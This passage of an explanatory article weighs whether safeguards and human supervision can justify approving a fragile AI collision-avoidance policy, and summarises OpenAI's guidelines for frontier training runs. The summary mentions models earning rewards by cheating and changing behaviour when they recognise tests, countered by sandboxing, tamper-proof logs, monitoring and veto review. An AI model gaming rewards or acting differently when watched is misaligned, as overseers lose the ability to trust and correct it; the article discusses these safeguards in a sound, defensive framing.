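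The claims also depend on one another. If the policy can't tolerate persistent errors of 3 degrees, the developer could extend the safeguard to cover them. But if the safeguard relies on the same faulty sensor, the same errors will affect it too.

The last row of the table allows the safety case to be revised. Suppose the developer assumes one dangerous command per 1,000 flight hours, but the logs record five in the first 100. Even without an accident, the safety case can no longer rely on that assumption. The operator would need to stop or restrict flights until the developer explained the difference.

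### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Some AI developers now want similar arguments before a system is finished. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run that trains the most advanced, or "frontier", models. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal to work towards. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

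The guidelines cover three technical areas, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on their release:

- Alignment training: developers review the training data and correct faulty environments and graders, so that the model doesn't learn to earn rewards by cheating. They also track whether it recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- Containment: developers run the model in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They keep attacking the sandbox to find weaknesses and store tamper-proof records of what the model does.
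- Monitoring: systems look for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

Another staff member must then look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. The senior reviewers include the chief scientist, the head of research (or a vice-president) and the head of safety, and each can veto the run. If a newly discovered problem could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to publish the findings of its investigation. 卜 reports that the company was still putting these measures into practice.

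Under these guidelines, reviewers judge whether a training run can continue without the model causing harm while it learns. Approval for use is a different decision, for which an aviation authority must judge whether a finished policy will stay safe for years across its operational domain. A model could pass OpenAI's review because its sandbox is secure and still be unfit to control an aircraft. Similarly, a collision-avoidance policy that trains in an isolated simulator poses little danger during training, even if the finished policy is fragile.

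The model also changes daily during training, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. This helps explain why so many of the measures are external to the model instead of describing its finished behaviour. The guidelines are therefore a precedent for requiring a safety case, but not for requiring intrinsic robustness, since containment and monitoring are external safeguards.

OpenAI's later text, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), covers these stages under separate headings: containment during research, monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment in external use.

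### Can a safeguard justify a fragile policy?

Opponents of making intrinsic robustness a prerequisite for approval argue that passengers need a safe aircraft, regardless of which component keeps it safe. Other industries already work this way. A pressure vessel, for example, can rely on a relief valve and doesn't have to withstand every possible pressure without one. If a simple safeguard provably keeps a system within its limits, refusing approval because the policy itself isn't robust could keep a useful machine out of service without making anyone safer.

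The X-62A tests support part of this argument, because Guardrails kept the aircraft within its limits even when a pilot tried to exceed them. Safety Nets support it less than they seem to, because they correct a network's errors in copying the table but not the effects of a false reading.

Human supervision could fill some of the gaps. EASA's Level 1 covers systems that assist a person who makes the decisions and carries out the actions. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but the person oversees it fully and can override it at any time. EASA also accepts that developers may be unable to meet every objective for a model whose workings are hard to understand, so its framework includes measures to reduce the remaining risk. A shortfall in evidence therefore does not automatically prevent approval.

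Supporters of the prerequisite can reply that a safeguard's proof holds only under its assumptions, which often include accurate readings. Human supervision has similar limits. A supervisor has little time to diagnose a false advisory in the last minute before a possible impact. A remote operator whose screen shows the same false position also lacks the independent evidence that a pilot gets from seeing the other aircraft. The weaving aircraft's advisories would not look obviously wrong one at a time.

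This reply is strong when the policy and its safeguard depend on the same information, but weaker when an independent sensor feeds a simple backup that has a safe manoeuvre available in every situation within the operational domain. Approval bodies may still reasonably choose to require a robust policy in such a system as a second line of defence when many lives are at stake, just as they require backup systems for reliable engines and controls.

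The choice will become more pressing as supervision decreases. At EASA's Level 3A, a person remotely monitors the AI system as it makes decisions and acts, while at Level 3B nobody supervises it. A developer seeking approval for Level 3B therefore can't rely on a person to notice a false reading, and must show that the policy, the technical safeguard or the two together will handle it.
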